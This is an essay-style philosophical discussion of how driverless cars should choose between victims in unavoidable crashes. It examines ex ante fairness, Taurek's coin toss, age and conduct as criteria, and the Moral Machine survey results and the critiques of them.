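How easily an inspector can identify a system's intentions depends on its design. Some planners receive an explicit goal and search for a sequence of steps that reaches it, so an inspector can read the goal directly. An effect is a means if a later step toward that goal depends on it. Systems that only maximise a reward have no separate goal to read. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest adding explicit goals and breaking the situation into parts so that good and bad effects have separate values. They think a complete black box cannot be verified. It could describe its intentions in words, but the inspector would have to trust the report.

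Most of the driving planners that researchers have described are closer to the reward-maximising kind, but testers can rerun the same scene without the victim, which courts can't do with people. The car that aims to kill dogs would swerve towards a single dog on the verge of an empty road. "Intention" in this sense is a pattern across many runs, so one crash may not reveal it. It is also a weaker notion than the one philosophers argue about, since it doesn't require the car to understand what a death is.

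The programmer's intention is a poor substitute. A programmer usually wants fewer people to get hurt and foresees that some will, whether the rule handles a particular crash well or badly. Good intentions also don't carry over reliably into a trained system, as the risky overtaking by Li and Okhrin's simpler systems showed. The programmer's intention does matter when the programmer builds in the wrong deliberately, for instance by rewarding the system for hitting a certain group.

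The operator's intentions matter for a similar reason. Someone could send an empty car down a particular street hoping that a rival will step in front of it, much like the relative who hopes for lightning. The planner might do everything right, and testing its trajectories would not reveal the plot. Bringsjord and colleagues face this problem with their proposed AI for guarding guns, which would have to determine what the person holding a gun intends before deciding whether to lock it. They list this as a requirement, but their simulations supply the person's intentions instead of inferring them from the person's actions.

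Scanlon's two uses of a principle suggest handling causes and intentions separately. The rule that guides the machine can refer to causes, by excluding any path whose benefit depends on hitting someone. A court or an investigator can consider human intentions later, when judging the people involved. Investigators would still need the planner, including its weights and its model of the scene, to rerun the crash without the victim.

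## Can a rule that minimises the number of victims be fair to each person?

The doctrine of double effect does not specify how to measure harm. A rule that minimises the number of victims uses the simplest measure, counting every death equally. Some people who die under this rule would have lived under a different one, and their families could ask why anyone was entitled to adopt it. The usual answer is that the victims themselves had reason to want the rule.

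Suppose you will one day be in a crash in which a car must hit either one person or five, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of dying is one in six if the car spares the five, and five in six if it spares the one. You would choose the rule that spares the five, and so would the person who turns out to be alone. Philosophers call this an *ex ante* argument because it assesses the rule before anyone knows who the victims will be.

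The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving relied on this argument when it left room for programs that reduce the number of victims and lower every road user's risk "in equal measure". Such a program would have been in the interests even of the people it later sacrificed, before anyone knew who they would be. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few recipients, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. But nobody chooses which patients will react badly, whereas a car programmed to minimise the number of victims steers towards particular people.

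The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke to the commission about dilemmas in January 2017. *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), which he wrote with Alexander Hevelke, discusses whether programming cars to minimise the number of victims would turn victims into instruments, create bad incentives or raise the risk for certain groups. A higher risk for certain groups would weaken the ex ante argument most, because that argument depends on everyone gaining.

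### When deaths fall but some people's risk rises

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 90,000 usually travel in groups and 10,000 usually travel alone. Each person has a 10 in 100,000 chance of dying in traffic each year. The town's cars then start using a rule that minimises the number of victims, which steers them away from groups and sometimes towards people on their own.

| | People | Risk before (per 100,000) | Risk after (per 100,000) | Deaths before | Deaths after |
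|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually in groups | 90,000 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Usually alone | 10,000 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Whole town | 100,000 | 10 | 6.6 | 10 | 6.6 |

The rule prevents a third of the deaths, but it makes the streets a fifth more dangerous for people who travel alone. These people know they travel alone, so nobody can honestly tell them the rule was in their interest. A closer medical comparison is a vaccine that protects nine people in ten but makes the disease worse for the tenth, when a blood test has already shown everyone which group they are in.

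The commission's condition excludes this rule, but "in equal measure" is stricter than the commission's reasoning requires. If the rule had cut the lone travellers' risk to 9, everybody would have been safer, though not by the same amount. The rule was accepted because it served each person's interests, and lowering each person's risk is enough to do that.

What we compare the number-based rule with also matters. Suppose the manufacturer installs it together with better brakes that halve everyone's risk. The rate falls from 10 to 3 for people in groups and to 6 for people travelling alone, so everyone is safer. But with the brakes and without the rule, the rate for people travelling alone would have been 5. A regulator who tested only the whole package would miss that the rule raised their risk.

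Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, expects such losses to be unusual on real roads, because people can seldom predict where they will be standing in a crash, so minimising total harm tends to even out their risks. His example of an exception is someone who regularly drives a road in only one direction, where minimising harm tends to mean hitting traffic going that way. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes also suggests that choices between victims are too rare to add anything like 2 in 100,000 to anyone's yearly risk. The lone travellers' complaint would then be small, but the ex ante argument still couldn't answer it.

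Berkey would accept the rule in the invented town anyway. He starts from an equal distribution of risk but allows departures that reduce total harm, even if they leave some people worse off. His position is defensible, but he gives up the claim that the rule is good for each person. He would justify a lone traveller's higher risk to her on the grounds that other people gain more than she loses.

### Three ways to choose without knowing who you'll be

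A supporter of the rule could ask the lone travellers to set aside what they know about themselves. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing how to organise a community of *N* people, with an equal chance of ending up in each person's position. If *U* is how well off each person would be, the chooser's expected utility is:

$$EU = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,U_i$$

This is also the average for the whole community, so a self-interested chooser picks whatever is best on average. In the town, that means accepting the rule, because it lowers the risk from 10 to 6.6.

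Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller apply similar reasoning to cars. Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that Gogoll and Müller treat the ignorance as a fact about drivers, who can't foresee their position in a future crash, while Harsanyi treats it as a moral requirement of impartiality. The lone travellers show that the supposed fact can be false. They don't refute Harsanyi, who would tell them to ignore their habits. But then they would be accepting the rule because it is impartial, and no longer because it is good for them.

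Theorists disagree about which rule people would choose if they didn't know their own position. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, follows John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in it. On this approach, they would use maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. One of the Munich planner's terms is based on the same principle. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives an example. A car can hit four pedestrians, leaving each a 0.05 chance of survival, or hit a wall, leaving its one passenger a 0.01 chance. In either case, the others have a 0.99 chance. The car hits the pedestrians, because the lowest chance of survival is then 0.05 rather than 0.01. If the lowest chances were equal, it would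 compare the next lowest, and if all the chances were tied, it would choose at random.

By these figures, hitting the pedestrians would kill 3.81 people on average, and hitting the wall would kill 1.03. Leben replies that any moral rule gives odd results if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who truly didn't know who they would be might prefer maximin. It is hard to see why they would, since someone equally likely to be any of the five would give up a 79% chance of survival for a 24% chance. Parfit (1978) notes in *Innumerate Ethics* that Rawls himself would not apply maximin to individuals. Maximin rejects the number-based rule when applied to yearly risks in the town, because the rule raises the highest risk that anyone faces from 10 to 12.

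Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, presents a version of contractualism that doesn't use the veil. Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an act is right only if we can justify it to every individual. Under it, many people's small complaints can't add up to outweigh one person's large one. According to Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Frick's version measures each person's complaint by their prospects before the outcome. A complaint against a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is then a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death.

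In the town, the rule lowers each group traveller's risk of death by 4 in 100,000 and raises each lone traveller's by 2 in 100,000. If the change in risk determines how strong a complaint is, a group traveller's complaint against doing without the rule is stronger than a lone traveller's complaint against adopting it, so Frick's view supports the rule. But the view compares one individual with another, regardless of how many there are of each. If 90,000 people travelled alone and 10,000 in groups, it would still support the rule, even though the rule would then raise deaths from 10 to 11.4.

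Frick's example of a trapped miner, Jones, also shows how his view differs from simply saving the most lives. Jones will certainly die without an expensive rescue. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner's claim is as strong. But if the money could protect 1,000 future miners in the same way, it would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that contractualism then goes too far and must be combined with other moral principles.

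### The person the car finally hits

To judge a rule *ex post* is to judge it by what actually happened to each person. If a car programmed to minimise the number of victims steers into a pedestrian and kills her, she loses her whole life, however small her risk was when the engineers wrote the program. The ex post objection is that she has still died for the sake of others.

In reply, Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. A paralysing vaccine would save them all, but each would lose the use of a leg. A risky vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and otherwise fail, so about 1,000 children would die. If we judge by outcomes, we should choose the paralysing vaccine, because no child's complaint about losing the use of a leg is as strong as a dead child's complaint. Frick asks us to consider one child at a time. A parent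 who valued life with a paralysed leg at 8 out of 10 would prefer the risky vaccine, which has an expected value of 9.99, and the same is true for every other child. We could later tell the family of a child who died that we had done what was best for that child.

He rejects a selective vaccine that would also leave 1,000 children to die, but where doctors already know which ones. Those children have no chance of benefiting, so we can't justify the vaccine to them in the same way.

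Rüger objects that a lot now depends on what we know. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one hostage, Zeta, whose thin glass won't stop the bullet, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will save them but leave them slightly disfigured for life. Contractualists would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is behind the thin glass, each hostage has a better prospect if the villain shoots at the thin-glass box (9.62 out of 10, against 9.52). Frick's view then seems to require letting one hostage die to spare the other 25 a slight disfigurement. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should change whom we ought to save.

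The example matters for cars because a car's planner has information that its engineer lacked. The engineer writes the rule before anyone is in danger, but when the car applies it, the sensors show where the person at risk is standing, even if they don't reveal her name. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for risk that merely reflects someone's ignorance. On that view, the hostage behind the thin glass seems to have a full complaint even when nobody can see her, while a pedestrian years away from a crash may have only a small one. Rüger doubts that objective chances of this kind exist.

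The ex post objection would rule out too much if it were the whole of morality. Anyone who licenses ordinary cars for a large country can be sure that the cars will kill somebody next year, and most journeys are for purposes much less important than a life. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, therefore proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under. This view can hold that a society may allow a risky activity and still owe something to the people it hurts. The ex ante view has more difficulty explaining that debt, as *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues. Telling a widow that her husband had benefited from a carmaker's rule would explain why the carmaker installed it, but wouldn't show that the carmaker owed her nothing.

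Hübner and White give a more troubling example, the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery". Everyone gets a number. Whenever doctors could save two or more patients with transplants but have no donor organs, a computer picks a number at random, and doctors kill the person who has it for their organs. Everyone would have a better chance of a long life under the lottery, so the ex ante argument seems to support it, yet most people think it would be monstrous.

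A defender of cars that minimise the number of victims can point out that the surgeon uses the victim's body to save the patients, while a car that must hit someone is in the position of Foot's tram driver, who should do the least injury he can. Hübner and White acknowledge that Foot might say this. The reply works for the car, but it relies on a distinction between kinds of killing, so lowering everyone's risk can't be enough by itself to justify a rule.

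### Are five deaths worse than one?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that it is worse for more people to die, which everyone discussed so far has assumed. He used Foot's case, in which a scarce drug can save either one patient or five, and named the one patient David.

Taurek thought you may give the drug to David if he is your friend. But friendship wouldn't release you from a real duty to save the five, such as a contract promising them the drug, so Taurek concluded that you had no duty to save them. He then supposed that the drug belonged to David. Few people would expect David to die for five strangers, and if you told him that five deaths are worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as he would, and nobody would lose five. Taurek thought it would be fair to toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of surviving.

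Parfit replied that David may keep the drug because the life at stake is his own. This permission is *agent-relative*, meaning that only the person who would bear the loss has it. Perhaps you may save your own arm when you could have saved a stranger's life. If so, Taurek's reasoning implies that you may also save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die when you would lose nothing by either rescue, which hardly anyone believes.

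Parfit also defended adding up harms. Taurek had written that many people's headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. Parfit agreed that nobody feels the total, but he thought fifty headaches could together be as bad as a migraine, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. His replies seem even stronger when a car makes the choice than when a person does. An empty car has no life to lose and no friend to prefer, so the permissions that made Taurek's examples persuasive don't apply to it.

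Another reply, which Scanlon took from Kamm, starts with one person on each side, so that their claims balance. If a second person joins one side and we still toss a coin, her presence has made no difference, as though her life didn't count. Otsuka disputes this argument, but Rüger thinks two equal claims should defeat one whether or not the argument succeeds.

Even if the extra person must make a difference, it doesn't follow that the larger group must always win. Jens Timmermann and others favour lotteries in which a group's chance grows with its size. With one person on one side and five on the other, the options compare like this:

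| Method | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Lottery weighted by numbers | 17% | 83% | 1.67 |
| Always save the five | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The weighted lottery gives the one person some chance, but it saves two-thirds of a life fewer on average than always saving the five. If you were equally likely to be any of the six, your chance of surviving would be 72% with the lottery and 83% if rescuers always saved the five. The ex ante argument therefore counts against the lottery. The lottery's appeal is that everyone still has a chance of being saved when the choice comes. A car that drew lots would also make life somewhat safer for the town's lone travellers, because it would sometimes spare them.

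### Passengers against bystanders

A person who walks everywhere has much the same complaint as the lone travellers. A car that follows a number-based rule will hit one pedestrian if that is the only way to save its three passengers from a fatal crash into a wall. People who are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians may still gain from the rule overall, but people who are always on foot may not.

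In a 2016 study of Americans by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, which Hübner and White discuss, most people praised cars that would sacrifice their occupants to minimise casualties. But a majority said they would not buy such a car and would object to a law requiring them.

Gogoll and Müller explain why letting owners choose would turn out badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner's yearly risk is 4 in a million if every car minimises harm and 6 in a million if every car protects its own occupants. An owner's risk falls to 3 if only she switches to the protective setting, and is 7 if everyone switches except her. Each owner is safer with the protective setting whatever the others do, so they all choose it and face a risk of 6 instead of 4. Even people willing to accept some risk for strangers will switch if they aren't willing to be the only ones accepting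 it. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the harm-minimising setting should be compulsory.

Bonnefon and colleagues feared that a law requiring driverless cars to minimise the number of victims could put people off the cars, and that the delay might cause more deaths than the rule prevented. The concern is reasonable, but it rests on surveys of what people said they would buy. People now ride in Waymo's cars although the company doesn't publish whose safety its planning software prioritises, so riders may care less about the rule than survey respondents did.

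Berkey thinks manufacturers should tell customers how much safer driverless cars are overall, instead of selling them priority over other people. He rejects the defence that passenger-first cars would still make everyone safer than human drivers do, because a fairer program could do so too. In one example, a bus has swerved into the path of a driverless car on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of taking all 31 people on board over the edge. If the car steers into the rock wall, its only occupant has a 10% risk of death. A passenger-first car would keep going to protect its occupant, even though about 28 deaths would be expected on the bus.

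He also expects the people in driverless cars to be richer, at least at first, so the wealthy could buy safety on the road by putting others at greater risk. He concedes that cheap robotaxi rides would weaken this point. He advises companies not to be the first to sell passenger-first cars, but says that once one has done so, it is probably acceptable for the others to follow. That is a good reason for a legislature to act before the first company does, as the EU has done.

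Berkey argues that the number-based rule may not hold when the people outside the car are on foot. Like Kauppinen, he thinks that people who choose to ride in cars should bear more of the danger, because they bring it onto the road. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even if that is the only way to save several passengers.

The argument depends on passengers having had a choice. Berkey himself says that people who can't afford a driverless car shouldn't bear extra risk for driving an ordinary one. By the same reasoning, a disabled person who takes a robotaxi because she can't walk or cycle, or a child in the back seat, hasn't freely chosen to endanger anyone. Their lack of choice weakens the case for sacrificing them, but it doesn't entitle them to pass the danger to a pedestrian, who gains nothing from their journey.

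Owning a car does not give someone the same freedom that Taurek's David has as the owner of his drug. David only keeps something that the five had no right to, whereas the car hits people who have a right not to be hit.

Hübner and White would keep the number-based rule for people "involved" in a crash and give special protection to the "uninvolved". They offer two definitions of the uninvolved. The first is people whom the crash would not affect if the car took no action. The second is people who could reasonably expect to be safe where they are and haven't accepted the dangers of traffic, such as customers in a roadside café. Thomson describes a similar case, in which railway workmen have accepted danger for higher pay, while a picnicker is on the track because the mayor promised him that it was safe.

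The two definitions often give different results. If a car is skidding towards the café, the customers are involved on the first definition and uninvolved on the second. A motorist in the next lane is uninvolved on the first, because the car will miss him unless it swerves, but involved on the second, because he has joined the traffic. Hübner and White don't choose between them. The first protects the motorist only because of where the car is heading. The second has a better moral basis, since it depends on what people have accepted, but it wouldn't help the town's lone drivers. They have joined the traffic too, so they would still face the higher risk.

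## Should age, conduct or public opinion decide who is spared?

When a car must hit one of two people, a rule based on the number of victims forbids killing both but cannot determine which one to spare. In Patrick Lin's example, the two are an eight-year-old girl and an eighty-year-old grandmother, and most people who had to pick would save the girl. German and EU rules forbid carmakers to program a choice based on age when lives are at risk, so defenders of the ban have to explain why such a common judgement should not affect how cars are programmed.

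### Two arguments for sparing the young

The simpler argument is based on years of life lost instead of lives lost. If the girl can expect about 70 more years and the grandmother about nine, the girl would lose nearly eight times as much life by dying. Age can then outweigh the number of people killed, since two eighty-year-olds would together lose only about 18 years.

The *fair innings* argument, which takes its name from cricket, holds that some span of life, perhaps 70 years, is a fair share. Any further years are a bonus, and people who die sooner miss something that others got. John Harris, who later attacked the Moral Machine, set out this argument and the main reply to it in the 1980s.

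The two arguments agree about the girl and the grandmother, but not about many other pairs:

| Who is at risk | Counting life-years | Fair innings of 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 8 or aged 80 | Spare the child | Spare the child |
| Aged 20 or aged 50 | Spare the younger | No preference |
| Aged 75 or aged 90 | Spare the younger | No preference |
| Aged 40 with a year to live, or a healthy 75 | Spare the older | Spare the younger |

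Neither argument matches people's answers when researchers ask about a wider range of ages. *Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 survey by Cropper and colleagues in which the typical respondent would give up more sixty-year-olds to save a thirty-year-old than to save a twenty-year-old or a forty-year-old. Counting life-years would put the twenty-year-old first, and fair innings would treat the three younger people the same. Perhaps respondents were thinking of the small children that many thirty-year-olds have, which would be a reason to rank people by their dependants.

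### The reply from equal worth

Harris replies that everyone who wants to go on living has the same thing to lose, the rest of their life, and that nobody knows how long that will be. The grandmother would lose everything she has left, just as the girl would. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about hijacked passengers who would soon die anyway.

A supporter of fair innings can accept that both lives have equal worth. They claim that each person is equally entitled to a full life and that the grandmother has already had hers. This is a good answer to Harris, but someone who just adds up years can't give it. That person has to explain why only age should count, since sex, wealth, illness and disability also help predict how long people will live. Women on average outlive men and the rich outlive the poor, so a car that consistently maximised life-years would favour rich women.

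People who rank lives also tend to put disadvantaged groups at the bottom. In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle that chose which patients would get scarce kidney dialysis considered their income, occupation and marital status. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* mentions research on emergency rescue in which people always put those without disabilities ahead of disabled people. An age rule does not have to lead to such judgements, but adopting one means accepting that some people's survival matters less, and the next proposal may apply that idea to people with less power to object.

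It is also hard to decide where an age-based rule should draw the line. With a threshold of 70, a person's protection would drop on their 70th birthday. A sliding scale avoids that sudden change, but someone must then decide how many 60-year-olds equal one 30-year-old. A car would have to estimate ages from a camera image, and people aged by illness or hard outdoor work would lose protection early. The objection is weakest for small children, whom a camera can tell apart from adults by size. A rule that protected only them would need no fine distinctions, though it would still rank people by a trait.

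### Is age different from sex or race?

Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. Deborah Hellman thinks it is wrong when it demeans people, or treats them as having a lower moral status. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks it is wrong because it harms the people it disadvantages. Shlomi Segall thinks it is bad because it undermines equality of opportunity, which is unfair.

A car that gave black pedestrians less protection than white ones would be wrong on all of these accounts. It would mark black people as inferior and put them in more danger, throughout their lives, because of something they never chose. The same is true of a car that ranked one sex below the other.

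Age is a harder case because everyone who lives long enough is young and later old. Norman Daniels used this fact to argue that treating age groups differently need not mean treating people unequally over their whole lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone lives to 85 and faces a yearly risk of death on the road of 10 in a million. A new rule cuts the risk to 8.5 until people turn 70 and raises it to 17 afterwards. Each person's lifetime risk is still 850 in a million, but more of it comes in old age, when they have fewer years left. A self-interested person choosing at birth would take the new rule. This reasoning could not justify a rule that protected men at women's expense, because women would bear the added risk all their lives.

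The calculation works only for people who live their whole lives under the rule. Someone who is 75 when it starts will face a ten-year risk of 170 in a million instead of 100, without having benefited from it when young. Every current pensioner is in this position. A legislature could phase the rule in over decades, but a generation that never agreed to it might have to keep it going.

Fairness over a lifetime also doesn't answer Hellman's objection. If a town made everyone over 70 step off the pavement to let younger people pass, each resident would have a turn at both roles, but the rule would still be demeaning. Whether an age rule for cars demeans old people probably depends on how they are treated otherwise. Extra care for children could just express concern for them. But in a country where politicians already describe the old as a burden, a rule that sends cars towards old people is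 likely to demean them.

Age is a better criterion than sex or race for deciding who is spared, and the unfairness account may permit its use. But the argument for using age depends on a stable rule, a long transition and a society that respects its old people, and no carmaker can guarantee any of these.

### Should people who break the rules have less protection?

Conduct differs from traits such as age because people usually control it. If a car must hit either a pedestrian who crossed on red or one who waited for green, the one who crossed on red helped create the danger and could have avoided it by waiting. A rule that puts the harm on that person can still value both lives equally. Its justification can be that both had the same protection and one gave some of it up.

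Many people find this convincing, even when it means saving fewer lives. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge a human or robot lifeguard after two drunk motorboaters crashed into a fisherman's boat. The lifeguard had time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters. Participants thought better of a robot that saved the one innocent man than of one that saved the two who had caused the crash. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally to blame, they preferred the robot to save two. But the study tested only whom to rescue, so it doesn't show that people would let a robot kill two guilty people to save one innocent person.

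The obvious objection to favoring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers is that death is a grossly excessive penalty for jaywalking. Supporters can reply that the car isn't punishing anybody, since someone will be hit whatever it does. That reply works well when conduct only breaks a tie between two people who would suffer the same injury, but it is much weaker if the car would kill two jaywalkers to spare one law-abiding pedestrian, because one more person dies than necessary.

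Fault also comes in degrees that a car can't detect, as in Kauppinen's case of the person running for his life. Habla and colleagues describe research by Covey and colleagues on rail accidents, in which people valued preventing a death about half as much when the victim was to blame, unless the victim was a child. A car that followed public opinion about blame would therefore need to estimate age too.

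A conduct rule can also burden the poor more than the rich. If a city puts its crossings a kilometre apart in poor districts and on every corner in rich ones, people in the poor districts will break the rules more often, mostly for reasons other than recklessness. A narrow tie-breaker based on conduct is still easier to defend than any ranking by age, provided the car treats every child as blameless and ignores faults it can't identify with confidence.

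### What the Moral Machine found

Much of the evidence about public opinion comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Each user saw pictures of a driverless car whose crash would kill one of two groups, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site filled each group with one to five characters from a set of 20 that included a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

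A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The site also varied whether staying on course would spare a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so users almost never saw the same one twice.

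The researchers measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, it is:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

They averaged this over all the other factors. A value of 0 would mean that age made no difference. The actual value was 0.49. Since sparing one group meant killing the other, users saved the young about three times in four. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the values for all nine factors:

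| Preference for sparing | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over large people | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Those spared if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman were the characters users spared most. Criminals did worse than dogs.

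Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists mostly of Latin American countries, along with France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people more than the others. All three favoured law-abiding pedestrians to about the same extent.

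People in more unequal countries more strongly preferred to save high-status characters, and people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. The researchers suggest that people who see rules often broken and rarely punished judge jaywalkers less harshly.

The sample was huge but self-selected, and the researchers warned policymakers not to treat it as conclusive evidence of what societies want. The dilemmas also assumed that the car could identify everyone and predict with certainty who would die. Researchers have since tested language models on the same nine factors, as in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025).

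### Did the experiment create the preferences it measured?

Someone who thinks a car should ignore sex could not say so on the Moral Machine, because every answer killed one group or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, with 2,352 participants from the United States and Britain. They gave half the participants two options, such as killing old people to save children or the reverse. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

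When participants had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was offered as a third option. The share who saved children fell from 96.1% to 22.2% when equal treatment was offered, and 77.3% chose equal treatment. Support for saving more lives also fell, from 99.6% to 60.0%.

Bigman and Gray asked what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made users choose between black and white people. The combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would have concluded that the public wanted racist cars. They thought the same was true of sex, age and status.

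In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that only the third option avoided the word "kill". The option could equally have been described as a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring age fell to 61.1%, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. Conduct was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

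The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from sliders that users could adjust after their 13 decisions. Each factor had its own slider, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding. The most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was the midpoint, although in the dilemmas these users had favoured people of high status. The researchers concluded that the dilemmas had exposed a bias that users probably wouldn't want a car to act on.

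The slider data are weaker evidence about age than they look. Each slider started at the website's estimate of the user's own preference, so someone who had just saved several children had to contradict their earlier choices to move it to the midpoint. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a wish to stay consistent may have kept people from doing so. They also note that "equally" is ambiguous, since it could mean ignoring personal features or tossing a coin. A coin toss would kill the larger group half the time.

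### What later surveys add

Ignoring who people are doesn't determine where a car should steer, so Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the vague third option with definite instructions: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. They gave 102 people nine dilemmas, each offering one of these instructions as the third option. Participants chose the impartial instruction 90% of the time when the victims differed by sex and 74% when they differed by status, but only 41% when they differed by age.

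Bigman thus helped to write one study in which most people wanted cars to ignore age and another in which most people didn't:

| Study | Impartial option | Chose it | Saved the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, two options | None | – | 96.1% |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat both equally | 77.3% | 22.2% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Ignore personal features | 61.1% | 38.8% |
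| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41.2% | 58.8% |

The last study was small, and its options differ too much from those in the earlier studies for a strict comparison. But people seem to be less attached to impartiality about age when the question explains what impartiality would involve. Their opposition to ranking by sex hardly changes with the wording, so surveys support the legal ban on ranking by sex much more firmly than the ban on ranking by age.

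Habla and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes about a car that suddenly meets a fallen rock. It can hit the rock and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill pedestrians on a crossing. Respondents sacrificed the passengers in 78% of choices. The figure was 61% in a second group, who were told that the pedestrians were jaywalking, and 89% in a third, who were told that the pedestrians were children. Some of the apparent preference for sparing pedestrians may have been a preference for not swerving, since going straight always spared them.

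Only 20% of the Swedish respondents chose the larger group every time. On average, respondents would have the car swerve into one innocent adult only if it carried about four passengers. The number fell to about two if the adult was jaywalking and rose to six if the pedestrian was a child. When a pedestrian was going to die anyway, respondents gave each additional pedestrian about as much weight as a passenger, provided all were blameless adults. They seem to accept a rule based on numbers only after overcoming a strong reluctance to kill a bystander.

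People's answers about whether numbers should count also depend on the options they are given. *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) found strong support in three experiments for giving passengers and pedestrians a 50:50 chance, even when one life was at stake on one side and many on the other. This is Taurek's coin toss, which saves the smaller group about half the time, although hardly any of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a car to save the smaller group.

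### What people prefer and what a rule may impose

Even a perfect survey would only establish what people want. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) traces how the Moral Machine's record of preferences came to be treated as a standard for acting morally. According to Awad, the project was supposed to be purely descriptive, but later work proposed using its data to automate decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that even combined preferences are only facts about what people prefer, and that such facts can't by themselves show what a machine ought to do.

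The method of combining them causes another problem. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed inferring a list of weights *θ* for each participant, one for every feature of a dilemma, and averaging the lists. A car would describe each option by its features *x* and choose the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \bar{\theta}\cdot x$$

Suppose 60% of people give the young a weight of +1 and 40%, who put respect for elders first, give them −1. The average is +0.2, so a car that follows it saves the younger person every time when nothing else differs, and the 40% have no influence on the outcome. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticises averaging preferences because it lets the majority override the minority in this way.

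Harris objects to the whole enterprise. Paulo and colleagues report that he compares it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. He also argues that necessity doesn't entitle anyone to kill an innocent person, citing an 1884 English case in which a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy. In his view, people can't authorize such killing, which the courts refused to permit, with a few unconsidered clicks on a game-like website.

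Paulo and colleagues answer that a democracy can change its laws, within the limits of constitutional rights, and that a regulator writing a general rule is in a different position from starving sailors. They also doubt that experts do much better, since researchers have found no level of philosophical training that stops the order and wording of dilemmas from affecting people's judgements. That is a fair reason not to leave the matter to philosophers, but it is little reason to rely on surveys, because order and wording affect those answers too.

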